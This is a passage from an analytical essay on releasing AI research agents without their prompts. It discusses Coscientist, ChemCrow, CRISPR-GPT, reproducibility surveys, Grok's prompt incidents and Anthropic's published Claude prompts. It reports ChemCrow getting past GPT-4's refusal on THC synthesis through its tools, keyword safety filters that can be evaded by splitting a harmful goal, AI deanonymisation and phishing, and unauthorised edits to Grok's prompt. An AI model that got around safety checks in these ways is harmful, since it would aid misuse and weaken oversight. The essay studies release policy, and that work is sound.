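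A scaffold may still matter for a fuller investigation. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a December 2026 study by researchers from ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and METR. The researchers' agent compiled files averaging 12,800 words on about 140 consenting volunteers. In one test, $16 of AI work matched what a private investigator did for nearly $300. Of the 89 volunteers who read their whole file, 27% thought the information could seriously harm them or someone close to them. The researchers withheld the agent's implementation because of the risk of misuse.

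### Why nobody can issue a patch

A software patch can't stop people from trusting a convincing email or make private what they revealed in old forum posts. Deleting the posts doesn't remove copies that others have already made.

Li tried coordinated disclosure, telling Anthropic about the problem within a day of the interviews' release and suggesting that it take the dataset down and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the public release of their interviews, and called the removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had done nothing more by 8 January 2026. Taking the dataset down might have protected some participants, but not those whose interviews someone had already downloaded.

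Partial defences exist against both kinds of tool. Mail providers can use language models to filter phishing, and employers can teach staff to check unexpected requests through a contact they already know. For identification, *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen's blog post about the study, recommends that websites limit bulk access to users' posts. Lermen is less hopeful about AI companies blocking misuse, because each step of the attack looks like ordinary summarising or searching. Users can reveal less about themselves, but the details they would leave out are often what make online communities worthwhile.

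Phishing has no patch to wait for, so a phishing template becomes safe to publish only when it no longer gives an attacker an advantage. That may happen as models improve. A team could check each year by comparing emails written with its template to emails that a current model writes from a one-line request. If both sets of emails worked equally well, withholding the template would no longer protect anyone.

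## Release choices for chemistry and biology agents

Agents for laboratory science plan experiments, and some also run them on robots. Their developers worry about dangers such as chemical weapons and engineered viruses, which are much graver than a phishing email. But someone with the complete software would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to carry out a harmful plan.

### Coscientist and the wait for regulation

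Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues presented Coscientist, an agent from Carnegie Mellon University, in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023). A user types a request such as "perform multiple Suzuki reactions" (a common way of joining two carbon-based molecules), and a GPT-4 model called the Planner works out what to do. The Planner's system prompt gives it commands for searching the web, running Python code, looking up equipment manuals and carrying out experiments.

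In the main demonstration, the researchers gave Coscientist a liquid-handling robot and a plate of chemicals, and told it to run two well-known reactions. The agent read about the reactions online, chose the chemicals, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. It got the name of one robot function wrong, then corrected it using the manual. Chemical analysis confirmed that both reactions had made the intended product. People moved the plates by hand but made no decisions.

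Boiko and colleagues cited safety concerns and said they would fully release their data, code and prompts only once the US had developed rules for AI and its use in science. This was not a code-only release, because they held back the full code as well as the prompts. In the meantime, they published examples of the experiments and a simpler version of the system, and let the journal's reviewers use the full system through a web application.

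Unlike the Illinois group, which built hacking agents, Boiko and colleagues gave a condition for releasing their prompts, but it was vague. They named no law, agency or deadline, so readers can't tell whether an executive order would be enough. Regulation by itself wouldn't make the prompts less dangerous. It might help if it required automated laboratories to check what their customers make, or gave developers a legal way to vet users, but the team didn't explain what it was waiting for.

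The simpler version lets readers see how the parts fit together. Boiko and colleagues warn that it may not produce the same results, so it is a poor way to check their findings. Someone who ran it and got worse results wouldn't know whether the published results were wrong or the simpler version was weaker.

Giving reviewers access was a better check, because they could try requests that the team hadn't chosen. But only a few people had this access, and using a web application doesn't reveal the prompts behind it. Readers need the prompts to judge how independently the agent worked. In one test, Coscientist had to find out which wells of a plate held red, yellow and blue liquid. It succeeded only after a prompt told it to think about how different colours absorb light. The team reported this hint, but outsiders can't check the withheld prompts for other hints.

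Boiko and colleagues added that others could reproduce the outcomes with existing frameworks for building agents. This weakens their case for withholding the system, since a skilled person intent on misuse could use the same frameworks. Withholding would still stop people who could run a finished agent but not build one, though few of them are likely to have a chemistry laboratory.

The claim about reproducing the work was probably right. Another team built a similar agent, ChemCrow, around the same time. The published paper also explains what each of the four commands does, and for some tests the system prompt included the "Getting Started" page of the robot's public manual. Much of the chemistry also came from the open web, and Coscientist retrieved Wikipedia pages in about half of cases.

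In 2023 the choice of model was a bigger obstacle to misuse than it is now. In a test of choosing reaction conditions over up to 20 rounds, GPT-4's choices improved from round to round. GPT-3.5 produced few usable results, mainly because it couldn't keep to the format the prompt required. Someone trying to misuse the tool with the prompts but only a weak model would have gained little, but models much stronger than GPT-4 are now widely available.

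It is unclear whether the full version of Coscientist has since become public. Open Coscientist, a package with a similar name, is modeled on a different system, Google's AI Co-Scientist, according to PyPI's *Open Coscientist* page. The Carnegie Mellon team may also have had a commercial reason for keeping its code private. The Bradford Era's *Coscientist uses artificial intelligence to enhance chemistry research* (2023) reported that two of the researchers, Daniil Boiko and Gabe Gomes, were building a startup to sell the technology. There is no evidence that the startup affected the release.

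### ChemCrow's missing tools

ChemCrow's developers published its prompts but not all of its tools. *ChemCrow* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) connects GPT-4 to software that looks up molecules, predicts reactions, plans syntheses and finds prices. The model writes down its reasoning before choosing each tool. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version with 18 tools, including one that operated a robotic laboratory at IBM, where ChemCrow made an insect repellent and three catalysts.

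The tools seem to account for most of ChemCrow's advantage over an ordinary chatbot. In 2023 tests scored by the developers themselves, ChemCrow's answers received 9.25 out of 10 for factual accuracy and GPT-4's received 4.79, even though GPT-4 had been prompted to act as an expert chemist. In 2024, four expert chemists also preferred ChemCrow overall but rated the two about equally on quality of reasoning, which is expected because the same model does the reasoning in both. Removing tools would therefore weaken a public version more than removing prompts would.

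The public *ChemCrow* package contains the agent but not every tool. The team attributed the gaps to "API usage restrictions and dual-use concern" in an early version of the package's page on PyPI, the main download site for Python software. (An API lets one program use another's services.) The current page lists only the API restrictions. Concern about misuse therefore played a part at first, but neither version specifies which tools the team left out for which reason. Some omissions may have been unavoidable, since one tool uses proprietary software for classifying reactions and others depend on IBM's services.

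The team may have dropped the second reason because it came to see less danger. In 2023, Bran and colleagues warned of "a significant risk of misuse". By 2024, they considered the risks similar to those of the individual open-source tools and thought that extensive precautions were "not currently essential". By then the team had also put some tools back, or at least added new ones, since the version history in Safety CLI's *Chemcrow* lists additional tools in release 0.3.7.

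The package runs once the user enters an access key for OpenAI's models, so it must include the prompts it sends. The experiment records are also public, which lets outsiders compare their own runs with the originals. According to the download page, however, the public version will not give the same results.

### Safety checks in code and in prompts

A model's own safeguards may stop working when the model is built into an agent. When Bran and colleagues asked GPT-4 and ChemCrow about the safety concerns of making THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, GPT-4 declined to discuss the synthesis, but ChemCrow used its tools and answered. The 2024 version of ChemCrow has its own safety checks, some in its code and some in its prompts.

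When someone requests a synthesis, the code looks for the molecule on official lists of chemical weapons and their ingredients. It stops if the molecule is listed and warns the user if the molecule closely resembles a listed one. The code also checks whether the molecule is classed as explosive. The prompts instruct the agent to check safety information before it continues. The program asks the user for permission before the robot starts.

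The checks in the code are more dependable because they run every time, whereas a model may overlook an instruction. A code-only release would also keep these checks but lose any safety instructions in the withheld prompts. Someone intent on misuse can delete either kind of safeguard, as with the approval steps proposed for hacking agents. Bran and colleagues present these safeguards mostly as a precaution against unintended harm.

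### CRISPR-GPT

CRISPR is a method of changing DNA at a chosen place. *CRISPR-GPT for agentic automation of gene-editing experiments* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that helps scientists design CRISPR experiments. A model called the planner turns the user's request into a list of tasks chosen from 22 options, such as selecting an editing system or analysing the results. Ordinary code then takes the user through each task step by step, and the model can't add or remove tasks along the way.

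The supplement to *CRISPR-GPT for agentic automation of gene-editing experiments* includes two of the agent's prompts. The planner's prompt instructs the model to act as a CRISPR expert, choose tasks from a table, include any prerequisites and reply in JSON. The prompt has only a placeholder for the table, and the supplement shows just three sample lines of it. The other prompt instructs a model to answer the program's questions on the user's behalf. One of its rules is to reply "I don't know" when asked for a gene sequence, so that the user has to take over. This rule may exist because GPT-4, in an example in the supplement, generated sequences that matched nothing in the human gene it was asked about.

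Most of CRISPR-GPT's expertise is outside these prompts. The team wrote instructions for each step by hand and gave the agent a library of about 50 selected papers. They also trained a small model on more than 3,000 questions and answers from an online forum where gene-editing scientists had been helping one another for 11 years. A programmer could learn how the system is organised from the two prompts, but someone intending misuse would get little help with an experiment.

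In their data statement, Qu and colleagues refer readers to a public GitHub repository for "additional data" but don't mention the agent's code, so it is unclear from the statement whether this was a full release, a code-only release or neither. The supplementary files include 20 complete chat histories and three videos, so outsiders can see how the tool behaves without running it.

CRISPR-GPT has software checks for two kinds of dangerous work. Users must say which organism they are editing. If the answer is human tissue, the program shows a warning, links to an international moratorium on heritable genome editing, and asks them to confirm that they understand the risks and have read the guidelines. If the request involves a dangerous virus or human germline cells, whose changes could be passed on to future children, the program shows an error message and stops. A separate filter protects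 patients' privacy by keeping long DNA sequences from reaching outside models.

According to the supplement, the program recognises dangerous requests by screening for keywords. This stops obvious requests, but the list covers only the terms its compilers thought of. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI scientists*, warn that malicious users may split a harmful goal into parts that each look innocent. The confirmation step is weaker still, because a malicious user can click through it. However, outside experts tested CRISPR-GPT through a website, and the team describes using a login system. People who use a tool this way can't remove its checks, whereas they could remove them from a downloaded copy of ChemCrow.

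### Later tools

Some of the researchers behind CRISPR-GPT have developed Screen-GPT, a prototype that designs large sets of gene-editing experiments. Stanford University offers it for licensing. Licensing lets the university find out who wants the software, but a licence mainly protects the software's commercial value and doesn't necessarily involve a safety check.

ChemMCP is a set of chemistry tools that a developer can connect to an agent. Glama's *ChemMCP* page gives its licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and change the code. ChemMCP's terms tell users not to do anything that could help create or distribute harmful substances, and make them responsible for how they use the tools. Such terms may make a careless user more cautious but won't deter a criminal. One of the tools builds on ChemCrow's public code, so ChemCrow's developers could no longer withdraw that code by taking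 down their own package.

Open Coscientist helps researchers generate and compare hypotheses. It keeps some of its prompt guidance in a configuration file that users can change without touching the code, so withholding the original prompts would be a weak safeguard. Its developers include sample configurations for biomedicine and cybersecurity. They call the tool "source-available", which usually means that people can read the code but may face limits on how they use it.

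| Tool | Code | Prompts | Stated reason or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscientist | Full version withheld, simpler version public | Full set withheld | Safety, until the US regulates AI |
| ChemCrow | Public without some tools | Included in the package | API restrictions, and at first dual-use concern |
| CRISPR-GPT | Not mentioned in the data statement | Two printed | None in the data statement |
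| Screen-GPT | Offered for licensing | Not stated | By agreement with Stanford |
| ChemMCP | Public | Not an agent | Users must avoid harmful work |
| Open Coscientist | Source-available | Guidance can be changed by users | Not stated |

### What the software can't supply

Laboratory agents remove some real obstacles. Gomes, quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU-Designed Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery*, called the need to know how to code one of the biggest barriers to using automated laboratories. Stanford University (2025) promoted CRISPR-GPT as making gene editing available to more scientists, with "no experience required".

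The evidence for the second claim comes from two beginners, a junior PhD scientist and an undergraduate. With CRISPR-GPT's help, the first switched off four genes in lung cancer cells, with an efficiency of about 80%. The second switched on two genes in skin cancer cells, with efficiencies of up to 56.5% and 90.2%. Both succeeded on their first attempt. They were new to gene editing, but they had access to a working research laboratory, which supplied much of what the first experiment needed:

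| Part of the experiment | Who or what provided it |
|---|---|
| Choice of editing system and target sites | CRISPR-GPT |
| Written procedures | CRISPR-GPT |
| Cells, chemicals and equipment | The laboratory |
| Growing and treating the cells | The researcher |
| Reading the edited DNA | Laboratory equipment |
| Analysing the DNA data | CRISPR-GPT |

The experiment had no comparison group of beginners using a textbook or an ordinary chatbot, so it doesn't show how much CRISPR-GPT contributed. It also can't show what someone without a laboratory could do.

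Physical work can go wrong even when the instructions are correct. When Coscientist sent an experiment to Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs experiments for remote customers, the code ran successfully but the equipment injected an air bubble along with the sample. Tang and colleagues point out that an agent could follow every step of a chemical procedure correctly and still produce a toxic gas. An experienced chemist would often foresee the danger, but an unskilled person misusing the agent might not, and might be the first person hurt.

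The cost model can include this work. If the laboratory stage takes p hours, withholding the prompts stops only people for whom

c0 + p ≤ b < c1 + p

A casual misuser of the imaginary hacking agent needed 2 hours with the prompts and 40 without them, or 20 times as long. If the project also needed 300 hours in a laboratory, withholding the prompts would raise the total from 302 hours to 340, or by about 13%. Few people who were prepared to spend 300 hours in a laboratory would give up over another 38. Many others would never get that far, because they couldn't get a laboratory or restricted chemicals just by spending more time.

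Withholding prompts could matter more if the prompts shortened the laboratory work. CRISPR-GPT also answers questions about failed experiments, and good advice could save a beginner weeks. A poor substitute prompt would then add to the laboratory time as well as the time spent writing prompts.

Someone testing replacement prompts could avoid slow laboratory checks by using a model as the judge, but the model may judge wrongly. In ChemCrow's 2024 evaluation, GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the fluent but often inaccurate answers of GPT-4 alone higher than ChemCrow's, while human chemists preferred ChemCrow's. An automatic search guided by that judge could have produced prompts that made the chemistry worse. Today's models are probably better judges, and a computer can check some planning steps without laboratory work.

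Outsourcing reduces the physical obstacles. Bran and colleagues described a hypothetical case of someone using ChemCrow to design a toxic compound and asking a company to make it. The customer would need no laboratory skill, and the main remaining obstacle would be whether the company would accept the order. Bran and colleagues note that human operators and expert chemists closely supervise automated chemistry platforms. For biology, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of companies that make DNA to order, keeps a database of regulated pathogens for screening.

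These checks apply regardless of which agent the customer used or who wrote its prompts. An agent's developer can support them by leaving direct access to laboratory equipment out of the public package, so that users have to request it from the company that runs the equipment.

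## What is lost when prompts are kept back

Because Coscientist's developers withheld its prompts, outsiders can't check how much help they gave the agent. Any code-only release creates similar problems on a smaller scale. Other researchers can't repeat the results exactly or see what the developer asked the model to do, and people who write their own prompts may end up using the tool without its warnings and limits.

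### Repeating a result

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) distinguishes between reproducing a result, which means another team obtains it using the original team's materials, and replicating it, which means another team obtains it using materials they developed independently. When a tool's code is released without its prompts, outside researchers can't reproduce the results because they lack some of the original materials. They can still try to replicate the results with prompts they write themselves.

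A successful replication with new prompts is stronger evidence than a rerun with the original ones, because it shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular wording. A failed replication is harder to interpret, since the new prompts may be worse than the originals.

Even with the exact prompt, researchers may get different results. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T).

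Suppose the clinic-letter program summarises a letter that doesn't mention a dose. At temperature 1, the model has an 80% chance of writing "not stated" and a 20% chance of inventing a dose. Treating each answer as a single token, the chances at other temperatures are:

| Temperature | "Not stated" | Invented dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |

Two teams using the same prompt and model could report error rates of 6% and 33% if the developer never stated the temperature. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, exclude unlikely tokens when the model chooses the next one.

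The version of the model matters too, because companies often update a model without changing its general name. They may also add text to a user's prompt. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, with a system prompt that only told it to speak French. The model gave the correct date in French, so OpenAI must have supplied the date in a hidden prompt. A researcher who published all their own prompts would still have left that text out.

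### How often published results can be repeated

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 papers from two leading 2024 software-engineering conferences. Sixty-nine used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data. The team could get only five of the 18 to run. They repeated each of the five studies up to 30 times or until they had spent about $500, and checked whether the published figures fell within the middle 95% of their own results. Two of the studies were partly reproducible, and the other three were not reproducible.

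Some of the differences were large. One of the original papers reported that GPT-4 translated programs from Python into other languages correctly 79.9% of the time, but the reruns gave 46% to 55%. That paper didn't specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. Another paper found that adding certain information to prompts improved summaries of code. In the rerun, which may have used a newer version of the model, the addition still helped slightly for Java but made the summaries worse for Python and PHP.

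Results also varied between identical runs. In one of the partly reproducible studies, GPT-3.5 looked for vulnerable code, and the share of its warnings that were correct ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs. Someone comparing a substitute prompt with published results would need many runs to tell whether the substitute was worse.

Missing material was the most common problem. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 had gaps that Angermeir and colleagues couldn't repair. Eight papers didn't name their model, beyond calling it something like "ChatGPT". Only 29 reported the temperature. The team ran into further obstacles with the 18 papers that had looked complete, and some papers had several:

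| Obstacle | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| Missing files, such as individual scripts | 6 |
| Problems with the versions of other software | 6 |
| Errors in the code | 5 |
| Models that OpenAI had withdrawn | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that would not run | 2 |
| Poor handling of errors | 2 |
| An outside service that had changed | 1 |

Missing prompts don't appear in this list. Angermeir and colleagues found that 35 of the 85 papers neither reported their prompts nor described the templates, but they didn't count how many reproductions failed for that reason. So the study shows that researchers often leave prompts out, but not how much this matters compared with other omissions.

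A larger survey suggests that missing prompts are less common than Angermeir and colleagues found. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, checked 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 for seven kinds of reproducibility problem, and only 13.3% had none. Problems in the category that includes missing prompt templates, model weights and settings affected 9.2% of papers. Part of the difference may be that Siddiq and colleagues searched the published code if the paper lacked these details, while Angermeir and colleagues checked whether the paper itself reported the prompts.

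*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research on language models and security, found that 53 of 72 papers didn't identify the model precisely enough for others to reproduce the work. None of the 53 discussed the problem. If a team publishes its hacking prompts but names the model only as "GPT-4", outsiders still can't repeat the experiment exactly. The practical loss from withholding prompts is therefore smaller than it first seems, because many results in this field would be hard to reproduce anyway. But a team that carefully records its model and settings wastes much of that effort if it withholds the prompts.

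### What delay costs

The case for withholding prompts rests partly on the developer's ability to publish them later, but by then the model may be gone. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that the provider had withdrawn ten of the 15 models named in the study. Four of the eight models in one of its main comparisons, including the one that had come second, became unavailable about a month after the measurements. Nobody can now rerun the study as designed. The paper also cites researchers who published their prompts in full but could no longer use them after OpenAI withdrew an earlier model, text-davinci-003.

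Delaying the release of prompts is a serious problem for a team like Coscientist's, which promised to release its prompts only after the US had regulated AI. By then, readers will be able to see what the agent was asked to do, but they may be unable to repeat the experiment because the model it used may no longer be available. A developer who plans to release prompts later can reduce this problem by also testing the tool with a downloadable model, since anyone can keep a copy of its weights.

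Publishing other records can also help. The researchers behind *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) deliberately left out their raw prompts and the models' replies, but released enough processed data for others to check the counts, calculations and tables. They claim only "analysis-level reproducibility", which is an accurate description of what such a release allows. For a tool with withheld prompts, the difference looks like this:

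| What an outsider wants to check | With code and scores only | With the prompts as well |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the averages follow from the individual scores | Possible | Possible |
| Whether the tool achieves those scores | Not possible | Possible while the model is available |
| Whether the method works with a newer model | Only with substitute prompts | Possible |
| Whether the prompts contained hints about the test | Not possible | Possible |

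The last check matters most when a team claims that its agent worked something out for itself.

### What readers found in Grok's prompts

A prompt also records what the developer wanted from the model. The code of the clinic-letter program shows that it returns a list of medicine changes, but not whether the developer asked for all of them or only "the most important". A developer might add the second instruction to keep the list short and not realise that it would hide changes the doctor needs to know. A dishonest developer could add a line that favours one company's drugs.

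It's hard to find out how often withheld prompts contain instructions like these. Chatbots with public prompts give a better idea of what readers can discover. One is Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and answers questions on the social network X.

In February 2025, several X users noticed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), an xAI cofounder confirmed that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and the company removed it after people pointed it out. The users found the line because xAI didn't hide the prompt. Without the text, they could have noticed that Grok was avoiding certain sources, but showing why would have been much harder.

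On 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change that caused Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. This time, in a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could "review them and give feedback to every prompt change". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person bypassed xAI's review process, and that the company planned extra checks and a team to watch for incidents around the clock. On GitHub, xAI describes the collection as the prompts for its chat assistant and the Grok account on X.

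Two months later, readers of the published prompts reached the wrong explanation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI added an instruction over the 4 July weekend that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Willison guessed that this instruction and a nearby one about media bias were to blame.

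xAI investigated by running ablations on the prompt and blamed three other lines. One told Grok to reply "just like a human", and another told it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison found that the second of these had never appeared in the published prompts. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI explained that an update to its code had brought back a set of old instructions, which were live for 16 hours.

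xAI had published prompts without the code that assembled them, the reverse of a code-only release, and readers ran into a similar problem. They could read the prompts in the public collection but couldn't tell which ones the code was sending to the model. To know what a tool asks of its model, outsiders need both parts or a complete log.

The model itself can also be at fault. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking's objection that a small change to the prompt doesn't make other companies' models praise Nazis. On this view, readers who study only the prompt will blame the prompt for weaknesses in the model's training.

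Users discovered another problem just by watching Grok 4 work. When asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion, so it looked for what Musk or the company thought. The company then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its "independent analysis", and Willison could check the wording on GitHub.

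These cases suggest that outsiders can find some problems in a tool with secret prompts if they test it carefully. They are less likely to find the causes or to know whether the developer has fixed the problems. Grok had a huge number of users looking for mistakes, which a research tool for chemistry or hacking does not have. Only a few people might read such a tool's prompts carefully if they were published, though these could include the paper's reviewers.

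### What Anthropic publishes and leaves out

Anthropic keeps old versions of Claude's system prompts online, so readers can compare them. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) lists several new rules found this way. If Claude refuses a request over child safety, it must now treat the rest of the conversation with extreme caution. If someone shows signs of disordered eating, it should not give specific numbers or plans for diet or exercise. Claude may also decline to answer a complex political question with a plain yes or no. Willison also noticed deletions, such as a line telling Claude not to use the words "genuinely" and "honestly", presumably because the new model no longer overused them.

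Comparisons like this show what a company worries about and when it changes its mind. Willison likens system prompts to warning signs, which often suggest that somebody once did what they forbid. With a dual-use tool, other developers could use that kind of history to learn which mistakes to expect.

Anthropic doesn't publish everything its models receive. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Willison noted in September 2026 that the company doesn't publish the prompts for its agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork. The published prompts also omit the descriptions of Claude's tools, which he considers arguably more important for making full use of Claude.

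The omissions from a published prompt can be large. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) used a leaked copy to fill in what the official version left out, including 6,471 tokens of instructions for web search. These included repeated instructions not to reproduce copyrighted text and a limit of one very short quotation per reply. A user who had read only the official version would not have known why Claude quoted so little from web pages.

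In 2026, Willison held that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish such prompts. This seems to conflict with the existence of xAI's collection, unless he no longer counted it. In July 2025, he had criticised xAI for updating the collection by hand and suggested that it publish each new prompt automatically. Without automatic publication, the public copy can unintentionally differ from the one in use.

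### Losing warnings and limits

When a developer withholds a prompt for safety reasons, they may also withhold the instructions that made the tool safe to use. Suppose the developer of the clinic-letter program has improved the template over several months. It still says to write "not stated" if something is missing, and now has two more safety rules:

```
If the letter gives two doses for one medicine, copy both
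and add "check with clinic".
If the letter mentions thoughts of suicide, start next_step
with "URGENT".
```

The developer then publishes the code without the template. A stranger writes a quick substitute that asks for the same three fields but has none of these rules. The two versions might give these summaries, which are invented:

| What the letter contains | With the original template | With the substitute |
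|---|---|---|
| No next step for the family doctor | "not stated" | "review in six months" |
| Lamotrigine at 100 mg in one paragraph and 150 mg in another | Both doses and "check with clinic" | "lamotrigine 150 mg" |
| Thoughts of suicide, mentioned near the end | "URGENT: contact patient today" | "repeat blood test in March" |

Someone would have to read the letter to notice anything wrong in the right-hand column. The stranger may also trust the program more than they should, because the published paper reported few errors with the original template.

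A similar gap already exists between Claude's apps and its API. Anthropic states that updates to its published system prompts don't apply to the API, so a developer who builds a diet app on Claude doesn't automatically get the rule about disordered eating. The model's training may still make it careful. The developer can also copy the rule into the app's own prompt, but only because Anthropic has published it.

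Nobody seems to have removed the safety instructions from a research tool and counted the resulting accidents, so how much harm their absence causes in practice is unknown. Newer models may need fewer of these instructions. An earlier Claude prompt had a special instruction for counting letters, but Willison found that Claude Sonnet 4 could count the Rs in "strawberry" without it. An instruction can also fail to work. Another line had told Claude to check whether a familiar riddle had been altered, but Sonnet 4 still got an altered riddle wrong when Willison put the line back. A developer would therefore have to test the tool with and without each warning to find out whether it has any effect.

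### Publishing only the safety instructions

A developer can keep the safety rules in a separate file and publish it with the code:

```python
rules = open("safety_rules.txt").read()
task = open("letter_task.txt").read()
template = rules + "\n" + task
```

Anyone who downloads the program then only has to write `letter_task.txt`, and the code adds the rules automatically. Someone with bad intentions can delete the rules, but honest users get the developer's warnings without having to think of them.

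General rules reveal little about how a tool works. Claude's published prompt includes a rule against helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which gives a would-be weapon maker no useful information. The developer of a hacking agent could likewise publish a rule that the agent may attack only systems its user has permission to test. A list of the exact requests a tool must refuse could be a problem, because it shows readers what the developer thinks the tool can do. The developer could publish a broader version of those rules and keep the details private.

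The published rules may also work differently without the rest of the prompt. A safety rule could make the model refuse too much when someone combines it with new instructions, as the privacy prompt that Ko and colleagues tested did. The developer should therefore publish a few tests with the rule, such as a letter with two doses and the summary the model should produce from it.

When a developer publishes only the safety rules, readers can't tell whether the withheld text contradicts them and have to trust that it doesn't. If `letter_task.txt` told the model to "always give a single dose", the rule about copying both doses might have no effect. In a similar case in July 2025, xAI said that certain instructions had led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances to make its replies more engaging.

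Some rules work better as code. This function finds any number in the list of medicine changes that doesn't appear in the letter:

```python
import re

NUMBER = r"\d+(?:\.\d+)?"

def unsupported_numbers(changes, letter):
    in_letter = set(re.findall(NUMBER, letter))
    in_summary = re.findall(NUMBER, " ".join(changes))
    return [n for n in in_summary if n not in in_letter]
```

The program could show a warning whenever the function returns something. This warning would catch most invented doses, whatever template the user had written. It would miss a wrong choice between 100 mg and 150 mg, because both numbers are in the letter. It would also flag some correct summaries if the template included the epilepsy nurse's instruction to work out the new total dose, because the total may not appear in the letter. And it can't detect that a patient is at risk of suicide. A developer who plans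 a code-only release should move the simple checks into the code and publish the other safety rules as text.

### What publication rules require

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist about their paper. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, include the full checklist with their answers. Four of its items bear on withheld prompts:

| Item | What it asks for | What it accepts instead |
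|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | All the information needed to reproduce the main results | A detailed description, a hosted model, or access for some users, such as registered ones |
| Data and code | Open access, with exact instructions | Not releasing code, unless it is central to the paper |
| Experimental details | The settings that readers need to understand the results | Full details in the code, an appendix or a supplement |
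| Safeguards | Controlled use of released models or data with a high risk of misuse | Answering that the item doesn't apply, if there is no such risk |

None of these items mentions prompts, so authors have to decide where prompts belong. Cipollone and colleagues treated them as part of the information that others need. Their answers on reproducibility and experimental details both point to the prompt templates in their appendix. A hacking agent's results also depend on its prompts, so a team that withheld them would have trouble answering "yes" on reproducibility. According to the checklist, reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably.

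The safeguards item gives such a team some support. It says that authors should release high-risk models with safeguards such as usage guidelines, restricted access or safety filters, and another item lists gated release as a way to reduce harm. The safeguards item's examples are language models, image generators and scraped datasets, not prompts, but a team could reasonably argue that the same concern applies to prompts.

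Together, the items allow withholding, but outsiders should still have "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". A team that keeps its prompts private could meet this expectation by letting other researchers run the complete tool on a server, much as Coscientist's developers did for their reviewers. Releasing only the code, with no way to get or test the prompts, would probably not meet it, even though the conference doesn't require authors to release any code.

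Guidelines for software-engineering research are more explicit. Angermeir and colleagues checked papers against guidelines from 2025 that cover prompts, model versions and settings. They accepted a description of the prompt templates when the prompts were too long to print or changed from run to run. They also recommend that conferences make full disclosure mandatory "within the boundaries of what is possible", with exceptions for cases such as research based on sensitive data. They don't discuss prompts that are too dangerous to publish.

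Health research has its own reporting guidelines, called TRIPOD-LLM. Medical teams rarely have a security reason to withhold a prompt. They may need to remove examples taken from real patients, but they can usually replace these with invented ones.

Rules achieve little if nobody checks whether authors follow them. ACM awards badges to papers whose code and data meet certain standards, and its "reusable" badge requires them to be complete, documented and working. About a year after the 2024 conferences, Angermeir and colleagues found that half of the papers with this badge no longer met the requirements, if they ever had. Siddiq and colleagues also found problems in many papers with badges. So a reviewer could easily overlook a missing prompt file in a code-only release.

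Authors can show what is missing by listing each prompt they withheld, with its purpose, length and the reason for withholding it. They should also give the exact model version and settings, and say who can see the prompts and how to request them. USENIX Security already requires authors to analyse harms and benefits, and this explanation could go in that analysis. None of these details would help an attacker much, and other researchers would know before starting which results they could hope to repeat.

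## Controlled access as an alternative

A code-only release keeps the prompts from everyone, including researchers who need them to check the results. Controlled access lets only some people get the sensitive material. The simplest form is an email address for requests at the end of a paper, and the most elaborate is a secure computer on which approved researchers can work with the material but can't copy it.

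### Release on request

Fang and colleagues offered to share the prompts for two of their hacking agents with researchers who asked. Such an offer takes little effort to make, and readers can only find out whether the prompts will be shared by asking for them.

The best evidence on how often researchers keep these promises comes from medicine. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, checked every article that 333 open-access journals published in January 2019 and contacted the authors who had said they would share their data on request. According to the figures quoted in Meta-Research Center's *Promised Data Unavailable?*, 1,792 papers contained such a promise, 254 authors replied, and 123 sent the data. Only about 7% kept the promise, mainly because 86% never replied. Nearly half of those who did reply sent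 their data.

A smaller study of 130 trials, *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, had even worse results. Five of the teams had promised data on request, but the researchers followed the stated procedure and couldn't reach any of them. They did obtain data from four trials, though judging by the figures, none of those teams had promised any.

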